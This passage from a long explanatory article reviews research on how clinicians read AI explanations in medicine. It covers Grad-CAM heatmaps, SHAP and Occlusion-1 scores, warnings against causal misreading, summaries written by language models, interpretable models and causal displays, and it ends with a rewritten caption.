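Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its overlap was 24% lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29% lower. The gap was greatest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes. For lung lesions, Grad-CAM's overlap was 76% lower and its hit rate 66% lower, as one would expect from such a coarse grid. A reliable heatmap would be most useful for lesions that a tired reader might miss.

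The results for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, show that an accurate model can come with a heatmap that highlights the wrong place. The model recognised these devices almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.97, but the heatmap's strongest point landed on a device only 36% of the time. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model or the heatmap method was at fault. The model may have relied on something that usually accompanies a device, in which case the heatmap correctly showed which part of the image the model used.

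The maps did better than the second group of radiologists on consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung. Grad-CAM's overlap with the reference outlines was more than twice as high as the radiologists'. Experts probably disagree about where such a hazy area ends, so their outlines are an imperfect standard. Across all ten findings, the maps also tended to fit better when the model was more confident, but the relationship was weak (rank correlation 0.29).

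More recent results are mixed. The 2026 review cites a mammogram test in which the heatmap's strongest point fell inside the lesion 41% of the time for Grad-CAM and 30% and 35% of the time for two variants. In *PulmoX-Net*, a 2026 paper on a chest X-ray model, clinicians judged that 95 of 100 Grad-CAM maps agreed completely or partially with the expected region.

The tests differ in both task and strictness. Partial agreement is easy to achieve with a large patch, and the clinicians saw only X-rays that the model had classified correctly. Maps for X-rays it misclassified would have been more informative, since those are the cases where a reader needs a warning.

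Formal checks of explanations remain rare. The review cites a survey of 490 radiology studies published between 2016 and early 2021, of which 179 included an explanation method. Only one of those 179 formally measured the quality of the explanations.

### Does the map change when the model does?

Comparing heatmaps with outlines tests what the 2026 review calls plausibility, meaning agreement with what a clinician expects. Faithfulness is agreement with what the model computed. A map that marks a tumour is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the model relied on the scanner's settings. The reader can't tell by looking at such a map that it is unfaithful.

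Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heatmaps are faithful to what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's learned parameters with random numbers, one layer at a time, and made new heatmaps at each stage. This erases what the network has learned, so heatmaps that reflect that learning should change substantially. The heatmaps from several widely used methods hardly changed. They mostly traced edges and textures, which are in the image whatever the network has learned.

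Standard Grad-CAM responded to the changes in that study, but Guided Grad-CAM did not. Guided Grad-CAM produces a sharper image by multiplying the coarse Grad-CAM map by a more detailed one. On an X-ray it would trace the fine lines of ribs and vessels, but much of that detail comes from the X-ray itself rather than from how the model reached its prediction. Many readers would probably still find it more convincing than a blurred patch.

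Failing this test is strong evidence against a method, but passing it is much weaker evidence in its favor, because a heatmap can change completely when the model changes and still highlight the wrong part of the image.

### Higher accuracy, fewer corrections

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested how heatmaps affect diagnoses. They gave 113 American radiologists 50 chest X-rays each, seven of which showed at least one lung lesion. All the radiologists saw a model's score from 0 to 100, where a low number meant a probable lesion. A randomly assigned group also saw a heatmap.

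The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lesions that radiologists found and the share of lesion-free X-rays that they cleared. It was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with the heatmap. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. That works out to an average of about 14 false alarms per radiologist on the 43 lesion-free X-rays without the heatmap and about 10 with it. Fewer false alarms could spare patients needless CT scans.

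The heatmap had a less welcome effect when the model was wrong. Radiologists overruled 57.7% of its wrong outputs with the score alone but only 50.8% with the heatmap. The model found five of the seven lesions, and its balanced accuracy of 82.2% implies that it cleared 40 of the 43 other images. That makes five mistakes in all, and the results per radiologist work out as follows:

| Model's output | Correct readings with score only | Correct readings with heatmap |
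|---|---|---|
| Right (45 images) | 32.6 | 36.9 |
| Wrong (5 images) | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| All 50 images | 35.5 | 39.5 |

With the heatmap, each radiologist gained about four correct readings and lost less than half of one. The loss is based on roughly 280 judgements in each group and could well be due to chance. One would expect this pattern if the heatmap mainly made people more willing to agree with the model, as SHAP scores did in the blood-product experiment. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the model is wrong and which mistakes go uncaught, since a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary scan.

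In a parallel experiment by Senoner and colleagues, heatmaps had the opposite effect on corrections. Forty-eight factory workers looked for defects in circuit boards, and those with heatmaps overruled 96.9% of the model's wrong outputs, compared with 86.4% for those without. The workers had a picture of a faultless board on the screen, so when the heatmap marked a spot, they could compare it with the same spot on the good board and see whether a component was missing. A radiologist has no faultless version of the patient's chest for comparison, and a faint shadow may remain ambiguous.

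Other experiments suggest that the gain in accuracy isn't dependable. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. Adding the heatmap produced about one extra correct scan for every five surgeons, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The heatmap also always came last, so practice could explain the difference.

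The 2026 review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies of how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Five reported an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. The count covers every type of explanation and weights small and large studies equally, so it shows little more than that results vary.

### Boxes compared with example images

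A heatmap might help simply by showing the reader where to look. A 2022 experiment tested a similar idea with 220 American physicians, including 132 radiologists; the rest were specialists in internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight chest X-rays and then saw a diagnosis from a supposed AI tool, which was right for six and wrong for two. One group saw a box around the important region, while the other saw a typical example of the suggested disease for comparison. Three radiologists had prepared the boxes and examples by hand, so the boxes were more like an ideal heatmap than a real one.

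| AI's diagnosis | Physicians correct with boxes | Physicians correct with example images |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes clearly helped when the diagnosis was right. For a broken rib, 64% of physicians gave the correct diagnosis when a box marked the fracture, compared with 46% of those who saw a typical fracture on someone else's X-ray. A small crack is hard to find without knowing where it is, even after seeing an example of one. Computer-generated heatmaps are least accurate for small findings, so they might not have helped as much.

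When the AI was wrong, only about a quarter of the diagnoses were right, and the small difference between the displays could easily be chance. Nobody received the AI's diagnosis without an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much the boxes contributed to the errors. The boxes did make physicians agree faster than the examples did. Physicians spent about 19 seconds on advice with boxes and 23 on advice with examples, and the combination of faster and closer agreement held whether the advice was right or wrong. The type of explanation made no clear difference to how useful they found the advice or how confident they felt, so asking them would not have revealed the effect.

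### A model built to mislead

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether heatmaps protect clinicians from a biased model. They showed real patients with acute respiratory failure to 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states, and asked how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible in each case. Accuracy was the number of correct diagnoses divided by the total number of assessments, according to The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors.

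Everyone assessed two patients unaided, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a deliberately biased one. Chance decided which clinicians saw heatmaps with the predictions. Unaided accuracy was 73.0%, and the changes from that level give these results:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding the heatmap raised it by about 2 points, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The plausible range runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the heatmap may have helped somewhat but is very unlikely to have reversed the full loss.

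*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a University of Michigan news release by Malcom and Smith, describes a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps revealed the bias by marking irrelevant signs such as low bone density, so this was a fair test of their usefulness.

To benefit from such a map, a clinician would have to notice that the colour was on bone, realise that thin bones are a sign of age, work out that the model was using age as a substitute for evidence of pneumonia, and then discard the prediction. Most people would probably stop well before the last step. Ribs also cross the lungs on a frontal X-ray, so colour over a rib can look like colour over the lung behind it. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it means.

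The participants weren't radiologists, who might have noticed the odd placement more often. But hospital doctors often have to act on an X-ray before a radiologist reports on it, so the result matters for the people most likely to rely on such a tool.

### The same explanation, opposite effects

An average can hide large differences between readers. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images of its head. The model compared parts of the new image with parts of its training images, and the screen showed the matching regions with heatmaps and boxes. Unlike ordinary heatmaps, these explanations took the form "this looks like that". For example, the fetus is about 30 weeks old because this area resembles one in a 30-week fetus.

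Each clinician assessed 65 images in three stages, at least a day apart. Their average error was 23.5 days unaided, 15.7 with the model's estimate, and 14.3 with both the estimate and the explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation wasn't significant, and some of it may have come from practice. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying its estimates.

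Between the second and third stages, six clinicians improved and four got worse, with changes ranging from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. One clinician's estimates fell within the model's range 49% of the time before the explanations and 98% after, while another's agreement dropped from 97% to 69%. The second clinician moved away from a more accurate source, though the same shift would be desirable if the model were poor.

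Nicolson and colleagues found that nothing they recorded beforehand, including clinicians' age, experience and opinions of AI, predicted who would benefit. Clinicians who later described the explanations as helpful tended to improve, but the clinician whose error grew most had found it interesting to see how the AI reached its conclusion. Another clinician, whose error hardly changed, found the heatmaps and boxes confusing because they sometimes marked the back of the skull and sometimes the front, and because the example fetus was often in a different position.

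Sonographers normally date a pregnancy by measuring the head, not by judging its appearance, and none of the ten had used heatmaps before. With ten people, a few unusual responses can also account for much of the variation. Still, a hospital that tested this display and looked only at the average would have seen a slight benefit and missed that four clinicians did worse.

### When a reader could notice a shortcut

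The best argument for heatmaps is that they can expose a model that gets the right answer for the wrong reason. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network on pictures from a search engine to tell doctors from nurses. Heatmaps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. The researchers then found that 78% of the doctors in the pictures were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a more balanced set of pictures rose from 82% to 90%.

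Medical models also rely on shortcuts. The 2026 review describes models that recognised a collapsed lung by the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. It also describes models for pneumonia and COVID-19 that relied on signs of a portable X-ray machine, which hospitals often use for patients too ill to leave their beds. Such a model can score well in testing and then fail on an untreated patient or at another hospital.

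A shortcut is easiest to spot on a heatmap when it is away from the disease. If a pneumonia heatmap highlights a letter in the corner of the X-ray, a reader can see the problem without technical training. A chest drain is harder to recognise as a shortcut because it often lies in the same part of the chest as the collapsed lung, so colour there looks reasonable. Yet a model that relies on the drain would miss patients who don't have one yet. Shortcuts that affect the whole image, such as the contrast typical of one manufacturer's machine, have no specific location, so a heatmap can't show them.

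Clinicians who reviewed 100 heatmaps from PulmoX-Net saw signs of attention to artefacts in nine of them. A developer who looks at all 100 can investigate what those nine have in common, but a doctor on a ward sees only one map and, if it looks odd, can't tell whether the model has a recurring fault or the map is merely inaccurate. The case for using heatmaps is therefore stronger for checking a model before a hospital adopts it than for safeguarding each patient.

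Maps can still help readers catch simpler, individual errors. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a 2026 study of models that judge how far a cancer has spread, one type of explanation let readers check individual lesions on the scan and notice, for example, that the model had mistaken normal tissue for a tumour. It didn't let them check how the model had worked out a stage from the lesions.

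### What heatmaps share with numerical scores

Readers can mistake a red patch on a heatmap, just as they can a SHAP bar, for a fact about the patient or for evidence that the prediction is right. Different heatmap methods can also disagree about the same prediction. The 2026 review gives the example of one method highlighting a lung mass while another highlights the edge of the image. It warns against choosing the heatmap that fits clinical intuition, because readers would then be confirming their own opinion instead of checking the model.

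The main problem specific to images is that a heatmap highlights a region without labeling the finding that mattered. Two radiologists could agree that the map on an X-ray is correct while each has a different finding in mind. A heatmap-style chart of a patient's measurements over time avoids this problem because its rows have names.

Clinicians can't read a treatment threshold off a red patch, or mistake the patch for 57% of the patient's risk, as they might with a numerical score. The closest mistake with a heatmap is to treat the edge of the colour as the edge of the disease. A surgeon who did this when choosing where to take a tissue sample would be relying on a boundary that comes from interpolation and a display setting.

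Some heatmaps depend on a baseline, as SHAP scores do. Integrated Gradients, another common method, compares the patient's image with a reference image, and its pixel scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the two images. Developers often use a black image as the reference. But air also looks black on an X-ray, and a collapsed lung leaves a dark, air-filled space in the chest. Pixels that match the reference get a score of zero, so the map could leave that space uncoloured even if the model's output depended on its darkness.

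## Attempts to prevent misreading through design and training

GPs had apparently struggled to understand a chart of QCancer's weights, so Rago and colleagues tried two remedies, a simpler kind of score and plain text instead of a chart. The simpler score, Occlusion-1, sets one feature to its baseline value, keeps the others unchanged and measures how much the prediction changes. In the two-finding example, it would give low blood pressure 30 points and raised lactate 25. Many readers think a SHAP score measures the effect of changing one input, which is what Occlusion-1 measures.

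One of the study's invented patients, Joyce, is a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion, difficulty swallowing and loss of appetite. QCancer estimates her risk of stomach or gullet cancer at 31.9%. Her baseline is a healthy 40-year-old woman who doesn't smoke.

| Feature set to its baseline | Occlusion-1 score (points) | New prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty swallowing | +30.8 | 1.1% |
| Age | +28.7 | 3.2% |
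| Indigestion | +22.1 | 9.8% |
| Heavy smoking | +17.7 | 14.2% |
| Loss of appetite | +11.3 | 20.6% |
| Body mass index | −2.2 | 34.1% |

The scores add up to 108 points, more than three times the predicted risk, because they count shared points more than once. They therefore cannot be read as shares of Joyce's risk, so Occlusion-1 removes one misreading but makes another worse.

The text version can also be misread. One line states that difficulty swallowing "increased this risk by 30.793%", which a reader could take as a relative increase. That would put Joyce's risk without the symptom at 24.4% rather than 1.1%. The line also omits the word "predicted", so a reader could think the symptom itself raises the risk of cancer. A tumour can cause difficulty swallowing, but relieving the symptom wouldn't prevent the cancer.

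Ninety-four members of the public and 69 medical students each assessed four patients. Everyone saw SHAP charts for two patients, and for the other two, half the participants saw Occlusion-1 charts and half saw Occlusion-1 text. All participants were tested on which of four descriptions of the percentages was correct, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The paper reports results as odds, which convert to about 32% correct for SHAP and 24% for Occlusion-1 for a typical member of the public, and about 24% for SHAP and 39% for Occlusion-1 for a typical student. Only the students' result for Occlusion-1 was reliably better than guessing, and a direct comparison found no clear difference between the methods in either group.

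These results are worse than they look, because one screen earlier a note above each Occlusion-1 explanation had given the correct description in almost the same words. Printing a definition beside a chart evidently doesn't ensure that people take it in.

The participants also rated how well they understood each explanation, from 0 to 10:

| Explanation | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
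| SHAP chart | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Occlusion-1 chart | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| Occlusion-1 text | 6.6 | 6.7 |

Among the public, the format mattered more than the method. Switching from a SHAP chart to an Occlusion-1 chart made no difference to the rating, but switching from the Occlusion-1 chart to text raised it by about a point. The students rated the Occlusion-1 chart and text about equally, so the evidence for text comes mainly from the public. Rago and colleagues didn't test a text version of SHAP because they couldn't find a way to put SHAP into words that was both faithful and understandable. They also pooled the two Occlusion-1 formats when they analysed the comprehension test, so the study shows that text made people feel they understood more, but not that it helped them choose the right description.

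### Warnings that a score is not a cause

That test couldn't detect a causal misreading because all four of its descriptions were about the model. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) measured causal beliefs directly, but it used counterfactual explanations instead of feature-importance scores and concerned salaries instead of illness.

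The study's online participants had to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted to earn more. An AI system had predicted that he earned less than £30,000. The participants considered nine factors. Some plausibly raise a salary (an advanced degree), some are irrelevant (an office plant), and some are more likely to result from a high salary (a penthouse flat). For each factor, they rated whether people who have it tend to earn more and whether Tom should get it to try to earn more. Someone who distinguishes correlation from causation would rate the penthouse high on the first question and low on the second.

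In the first experiment, 93 people were in one of three groups. One group saw no AI system, one saw only its prediction, and one saw the prediction with explanations, such as that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. People who saw the explanations were more willing to recommend such changes than either of the other groups. The explanations had changed their beliefs about what causes a higher salary, but not about what correlates with one. They didn't think the factors predicted salary any better than the people who saw only the prediction did.

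In the second experiment, about half of the 271 participants saw a warning that AI systems learn correlations, that the explanations describe those correlations, and that a factor correlated with a higher salary doesn't necessarily cause one. The warning had its own page, and they saw a reminder before the questions. Among people who saw explanations, the warning lowered recommendations to about the level of those who saw only the prediction.

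The experiment is good evidence that a warning can correct a causal misreading, because it measured the misreading itself and assigned the warning at random. It probably overstates how well a warning under a bedside chart would work, because participants answered straight after reading it and some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. A clinician would see the same warning hundreds of times and might soon stop reading it. Algeffari and colleagues wrote a similar disclaimer and still recommended treating the highest-ranked features.

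Readers also can't learn from a blanket warning which factors are causes. Recommendations fell for almost all of Tom's nine factors, not just for the plant and the penthouse. In Joyce's chart, smoking causes cancer and indigestion doesn't, but the same warning would apply to both bars. A more useful note would distinguish between them, which requires medical evidence from outside the model.

General warnings about AI have a similar weakness. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested warnings about language models with 500 people looking for health information. The warnings lowered trust, particularly when they described health risks, but didn't make people more confident about deciding when to rely on the models. People who knew less about AI tended to lose more trust without gaining that confidence. Lowering clinicians' trust in feature-importance charts likewise doesn't teach them which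 readings are wrong.

### Instruction, baselines and normal ranges

Researchers usually give participants some instruction before showing them a chart, but they rarely test whether it helps. The German, Dutch and Italian interview studies gave everyone an introduction, an information sheet or a video. Rago and colleagues showed everyone a worked example. None of these studies had an untrained group, so they can't show whether training prevents mistakes.

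Medical education seems to help people find the longest bar in a chart more than it helps them understand what the bar means. In Rago and colleagues' study, 86% of the students and 72% of the public named the most important feature in at least three of four explanations, but the students were no better at recognising what a SHAP percentage meant. Training should probably concentrate on what a chart doesn't show. An instructor could show the two models from the comprehension section, which have identical SHAP charts, and ask what each would predict if the blood pressure were normal. Learners who answered 20% for both would discover that the charts didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

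Printing the baseline is meant to prevent a different mistake, which is assuming that a chart starts from zero risk or from a healthy person. Rago and colleagues' charts printed the patient's value in bold and the baseline value in grey, so a reader could see that Joyce's age of 65 was being compared with 40. Every chart had these labels, so the study can't show whether they helped. The healthy baseline was a sensible choice because it makes a score of zero mean roughly "no different from a healthy person", which many clinicians would assume anyway. With the Sepsis ImmunoScore, a feature score of zero instead means average for people with a suspected infection.

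Clinicians in the German interviews also asked for normal ranges. *VBridge* (2021) shows one way to provide them. A clinician who notices an important feature, such as average oxygen saturation, can open a line chart of the underlying measurements, which marks values outside the reference range in red. The same view highlights the periods that most influenced the model. The two kinds of marking must be distinct, because a normal value can influence a prediction strongly and an abnormal one hardly at all. Using one colour for both would encourage clinicians to mistake influence for abnormality, which the display is meant to prevent. A normal range describes healthy people rather than the benefits of treatment, so even a clearly marked range is not a treatment threshold.

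Other displays compare the patient with a group of similar patients, which could make the baseline easier to understand. Sheng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare*, identified this comparison as one of 12 recurring designs in 43 papers. Because some of the justifications for these designs came mainly from the designers' own views, the researchers interviewed 12 healthcare professionals. They then asked 14 interface designers to try the patterns in a workshop. The workshop participants found the patterns useful for planning screens, but that doesn't show whether clinicians would read the finished screens correctly.

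Layered displays show a short explanation on the main screen and further details on request. They address information overload more than any particular misreading. But if the bars are on the first layer and the baseline and warnings are on the second, a busy clinician will see only the bars, which are easy to misread. The doctors and nurses who used TREWS had little time to explore its details. The information needed to interpret a bar should therefore be on the same layer as the bar.

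### Charts that show change over time

An ordinary SHAP chart can't show whether a measurement is rising or falling, which matters in intensive care. *Explainable AI Visualisations for ICU Intubation Risk*, a trade summary of a 2026 study by Xian, Mehandjiev and colleagues, describes three charts that add this information. The model uses ten measurements from the previous six hours to predict whether a patient will need a breathing tube within the next hour. The researchers adapted a force plot and a bar chart to show several hours, and designed a heatmap that combines the measured values with their SHAP scores.

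They tested the charts on 206 clinicians with seven multiple-choice questions, then asked which chart the clinicians preferred:

| Chart | Correct answers | Clinicians who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Force plot over time | 92% | 30% |
| Bar chart over time | 90% | 15% |
| Heatmap of values and scores | 76% | about 55% |

The clinicians preferred the heatmap and rated it highest for usefulness and ease of use, but they read it least accurately, and about a quarter of their answers about it were wrong. A developer who relied on those ratings would choose the heatmap without learning about these errors. The heatmap holds more information than the other charts, so clinicians might read it better with practice, and its questions may have been harder. Average accuracy across all the questions was 78%, but it would have been 86% if the three charts counted equally, so the heatmap probably had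 more questions than the others.

The study improved on most by measuring comprehension as well as opinion. But correct answers about a chart don't rule out causal misreadings. The most influential feature was the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient was breathing, which staff usually raise when a patient is struggling. A clinician who read its score as a causal effect might conclude that giving less oxygen would make the patient less likely to need a breathing tube.

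The baseline may also mislead. To balance the data, the researchers included one intubated patient for every two who weren't. If the software used these patients as its reference, the scores started from a risk of about 33%, which is far higher than most intensive-care patients face in any given hour.

Adding time also multiplies the scores. Ten measurements scored hourly over six hours give 60 scores, and the software calculates a new set for every prediction. According to *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025), maps of these scores don't retain the contributions from earlier time steps, which makes it hard to follow how a warning sign developed. Suppose a fall in blood pressure has a large score at two o'clock and a small one at three. The patient may have improved, or the model may have begun to rely on a lactate result that arrived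 in between.

### Summaries written by language models

A language model can turn a chart into sentences, and clinicians tend to like the result. In *CHiRPE* (2026), a study of a tool that analyses clinical text, experts gave their highest ratings to charts of symptoms combined with a written summary. In the blood-product experiment, the clinical interpretation increased doctors' acceptance of the advice. Neither result shows that readers understood the scores better.

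*ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) describes software that sends SHAP scores, a chart and feature descriptions to one of OpenAI's GPT models, which writes an explanation for either general readers or experts. In early trials, ChatGPT sometimes confused the baseline with the prediction for the patient, so the developers added instructions that define both terms and state that a prediction is not a diagnosis.

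These instructions didn't prevent other misreadings. In the published example, a model gives a patient a 0.76 probability of liver disease. The summary describes a high level of GGT, a liver enzyme, as "possibly due to alcohol use". The scores don't support this. The records contain blood tests and basic facts such as age and sex, and the patients with liver disease had hepatitis C, a viral infection. The summary also treats a score of −0.03 for another enzyme, ALT, as a sign that its level "might be in a safer range". Most laboratories would call the patient's level of 27.8 normal. But a negative score can't show that a level is normal, as the white cell count in the Sepsis ImmunoScore sample illustrated.

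Dwiyanti and colleagues tested the summaries on five laypeople and two doctors, who rated their understanding of the explanations from 1 to 5. The laypeople's average rose from 1.55 with the chart alone to 2.64 with a generic summary and 3.28 with the tailored one. The doctors' average rose from 3.25 to 3.9 and 4.2. These ratings are only the impressions of seven people. The study asked no questions with right answers, so a layperson who wrongly concluded that the patient drank too much could still have given a rating of 5.

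A stricter standard would allow a summary to state only what would be true of every model and patient with the same chart. "GGT raised the model's prediction by 20 points" would meet this standard. Claims about alcohol or safe ranges would have to come from another source, which the summary should name.

Much larger experiments have tested explanations written by language models, but for skin images rather than feature scores. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the study behind the trade report on physicians' confidence mentioned earlier. It later appeared in *Nature Medicine* (Columbia DBMI, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*). In the study, 623 laypeople tried to tell melanoma from harmless moles, and 153 primary care physicians tried to diagnose a wider range of skin diseases. Each person saw the AI's prediction alone or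 with a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images or a written explanation.

The written explanations made the laypeople more dependent on the AI. When its prediction was right, their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points with the written explanation and 8.6 with the prediction alone. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1 points with the explanation and 14.6 with the prediction alone. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that laypeople found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

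The physicians' first-choice diagnoses improved by 17.7 points with the written explanation and 25.8 with the prediction alone, a difference that could be due to chance. As the trade report noted, their confidence became a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with the written explanations, and the benefit persisted when the AI was wrong.

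Xu and colleagues also conclude that the physicians resisted wrong advice. This is less certain, because the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy much. It also mattered whether physicians saw the AI's answer before giving their own. When they did, the proportion who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 percentage points with written explanations. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports both effects among physicians, which is another reason not to assume that medical training protects them.

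This evidence shows that fluent text can be persuasive even when it is wrong, so a written summary that presents a SHAP score as a causal effect could do more harm than a chart bar with no explanation. None of it tests whether written summaries stop clinicians from misreading feature scores.

### Models whose terms can be read directly

All the changes so far alter the explanation, not the model. Another approach is to use a model whose parts are simple enough to read without a separate explanation. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes the main family of such models, generalized additive models, which give each feature its own curve and add up the results. An explainable boosting machine builds these curves from many small decision trees, working on one feature at a time in rotation, and can add terms for pairs of features.

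For the two-finding example, such a model could contain the terms in the middle column of this table. The right-hand column describes the same model with its terms centred on a population in which the four combinations of findings are equally common. (Real models of this kind usually add up log-odds; points keep the example simple.)

| Term | Starting from a patient with neither finding | Starting from the average patient |
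|---|---|---|
| Starting prediction | 5 | 17.5 |
| Low blood pressure | +10 | +10 |
| Raised lactate | +5 | +7.5 |
| Both together | +20 | +5 |
| Prediction | 40% | 40% |

The middle column shows that 20 of the 35 points appear only when the patient has both findings, which the SHAP chart does not show. A reader can remove low blood pressure and the joint term and see that the model would predict 10%. This corrects the mistake of treating a score as the effect of changing one input. But the joint term falls from 20 points to 5 when the baseline changes, so even a directly readable model needs a label for its baseline.

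Readers can also check the arithmetic. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), a paper about ground that slides sideways, gives an example in which two features contribute −0.36 and 0.13 and a pair term contributes 0.25. It reports the total as −0.02 and the prediction as "no". The three numbers add up to +0.02, which makes the prediction "yes". A reader can find this error by adding the numbers, but could not recompute a SHAP chart by hand.

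An interpretable model can still be hard to read, however. Participants in Xuan and colleagues' study found a complete model harder to read than an importance chart. Developers may also be reluctant to give up accuracy. Xian and colleagues tried an explainable boosting machine for the intubation tool but chose a random forest, which had the highest AUC.

Making a term readable also doesn't make it causal. Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model was of this type, and experts could see that its asthma term was misleading, but they couldn't determine the right value from the model. In the earlier illustration, setting that term to zero would raise the predicted risk from 5% to only 11%, little more than half of the 20% risk that an asthma patient would face without intensive care.

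### Displays built on a causal model

A display can show how a treatment would affect a patient only if it uses assumptions about what causes what. Developers usually draw these assumptions as a diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The software can then estimate what would happen if a doctor changed one of the causes. To prevent the causal misreading, the display shows this estimate in place of the importance score that readers mistook for it.

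Everything then depends on the arrows. Suppose the four percentages in the two-finding example were risks of dying, and a doctor restores the patient's blood pressure with a drug that has no other effect. The same percentages are compatible with three diagrams:

| Assumed causes | Risk after restoring the blood pressure |
|---|---|
| Both findings raise the risk, and low pressure causes the raised lactate | 5% |
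| Both findings raise the risk, and neither causes the other | 10% |
| The infection causes both findings and the deaths, and the findings themselves do no harm | 40% |

The treatment would save many patients if the top row were true, but none if the bottom row were true. More records of the same kind wouldn't show which row is true, because the model's predictions are identical in all three.

Software that searches for the arrows automatically can go badly wrong. Hou and colleagues ran two such programs on the same heart-failure records. These are some of the results:

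| Feature | NOTEARS-MLP | DirectLiNGAM |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Strongest cause of heart failure | Strongest effect of heart failure |
| Blood glucose | Cause | Effect |
| Creatinine | Effect | Strongest cause |
| Blood urea nitrogen | Strongest effect | Effect |

Of the 22 features that appear in both diagrams, nine are causes in one and effects in the other. DirectLiNGAM was certainly wrong to make age an effect, because heart failure can't make anyone older. Hou and colleagues prefer NOTEARS-MLP partly because it made age a cause, a judgment based on medical knowledge rather than the data. The same check doesn't work for creatinine, because kidney disease and heart failure can each make the other worse. Neither program allows arrows to form a loop, so each could show only one direction.

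Researchers, including Martin and Haufe, have mostly tested whether causal methods recover the right numbers, not how readers interpret them. A causal display might well reduce misreading if experts supplied the diagram and trials supported its main arrows. If the diagram were wrong, the display would be worse than a SHAP chart, because a careful reader can still object that SHAP scores aren't causal, while the causal display would be explicitly presented as showing what treatment would do.

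### One caption, rewritten

A typical caption for the two-finding example might be:

> Low blood pressure (57%) and raised lactate (43%) are driving this patient's 40% risk of sepsis.

This version tries to avoid the main misreadings. It is an illustration and not a tested design:

> The model predicts a 40% risk of sepsis. It would predict 5% for a patient with normal blood pressure and normal lactate. SHAP divides the 35-point difference into 20 points for low blood pressure and 15 for raised lactate. The model would predict 10% if only the blood pressure entry were changed to normal, and 15% if only the lactate entry were. These figures do not show what treatment would do or at what level to treat. The SHAP points would add up in the same way even if the prediction were wrong.

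The new caption gives the baseline and the units. It drops the percentages, which looked like shares of the patient's risk, and the word "driving", which suggests a cause. The two extra predictions show how the model's output would change if an entry were different, which readers often try to judge from the length of a bar. Tešić and Hahn's results suggest that counterfactual explanations like these can encourage causal beliefs, so the caption refers to changing an "entry" and the warning about treatment follows immediately.

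The caption is also several times as long as the original, and many of Rago and colleagues' participants missed a definition printed right above the chart. If a hospital had room for only part of the caption, the sentence about 20 and 15 points would be the best one to cut. A clinician can learn more about how the model handles this patient from the predictions with normal entries, which are also harder to mistake for shares of the risk.
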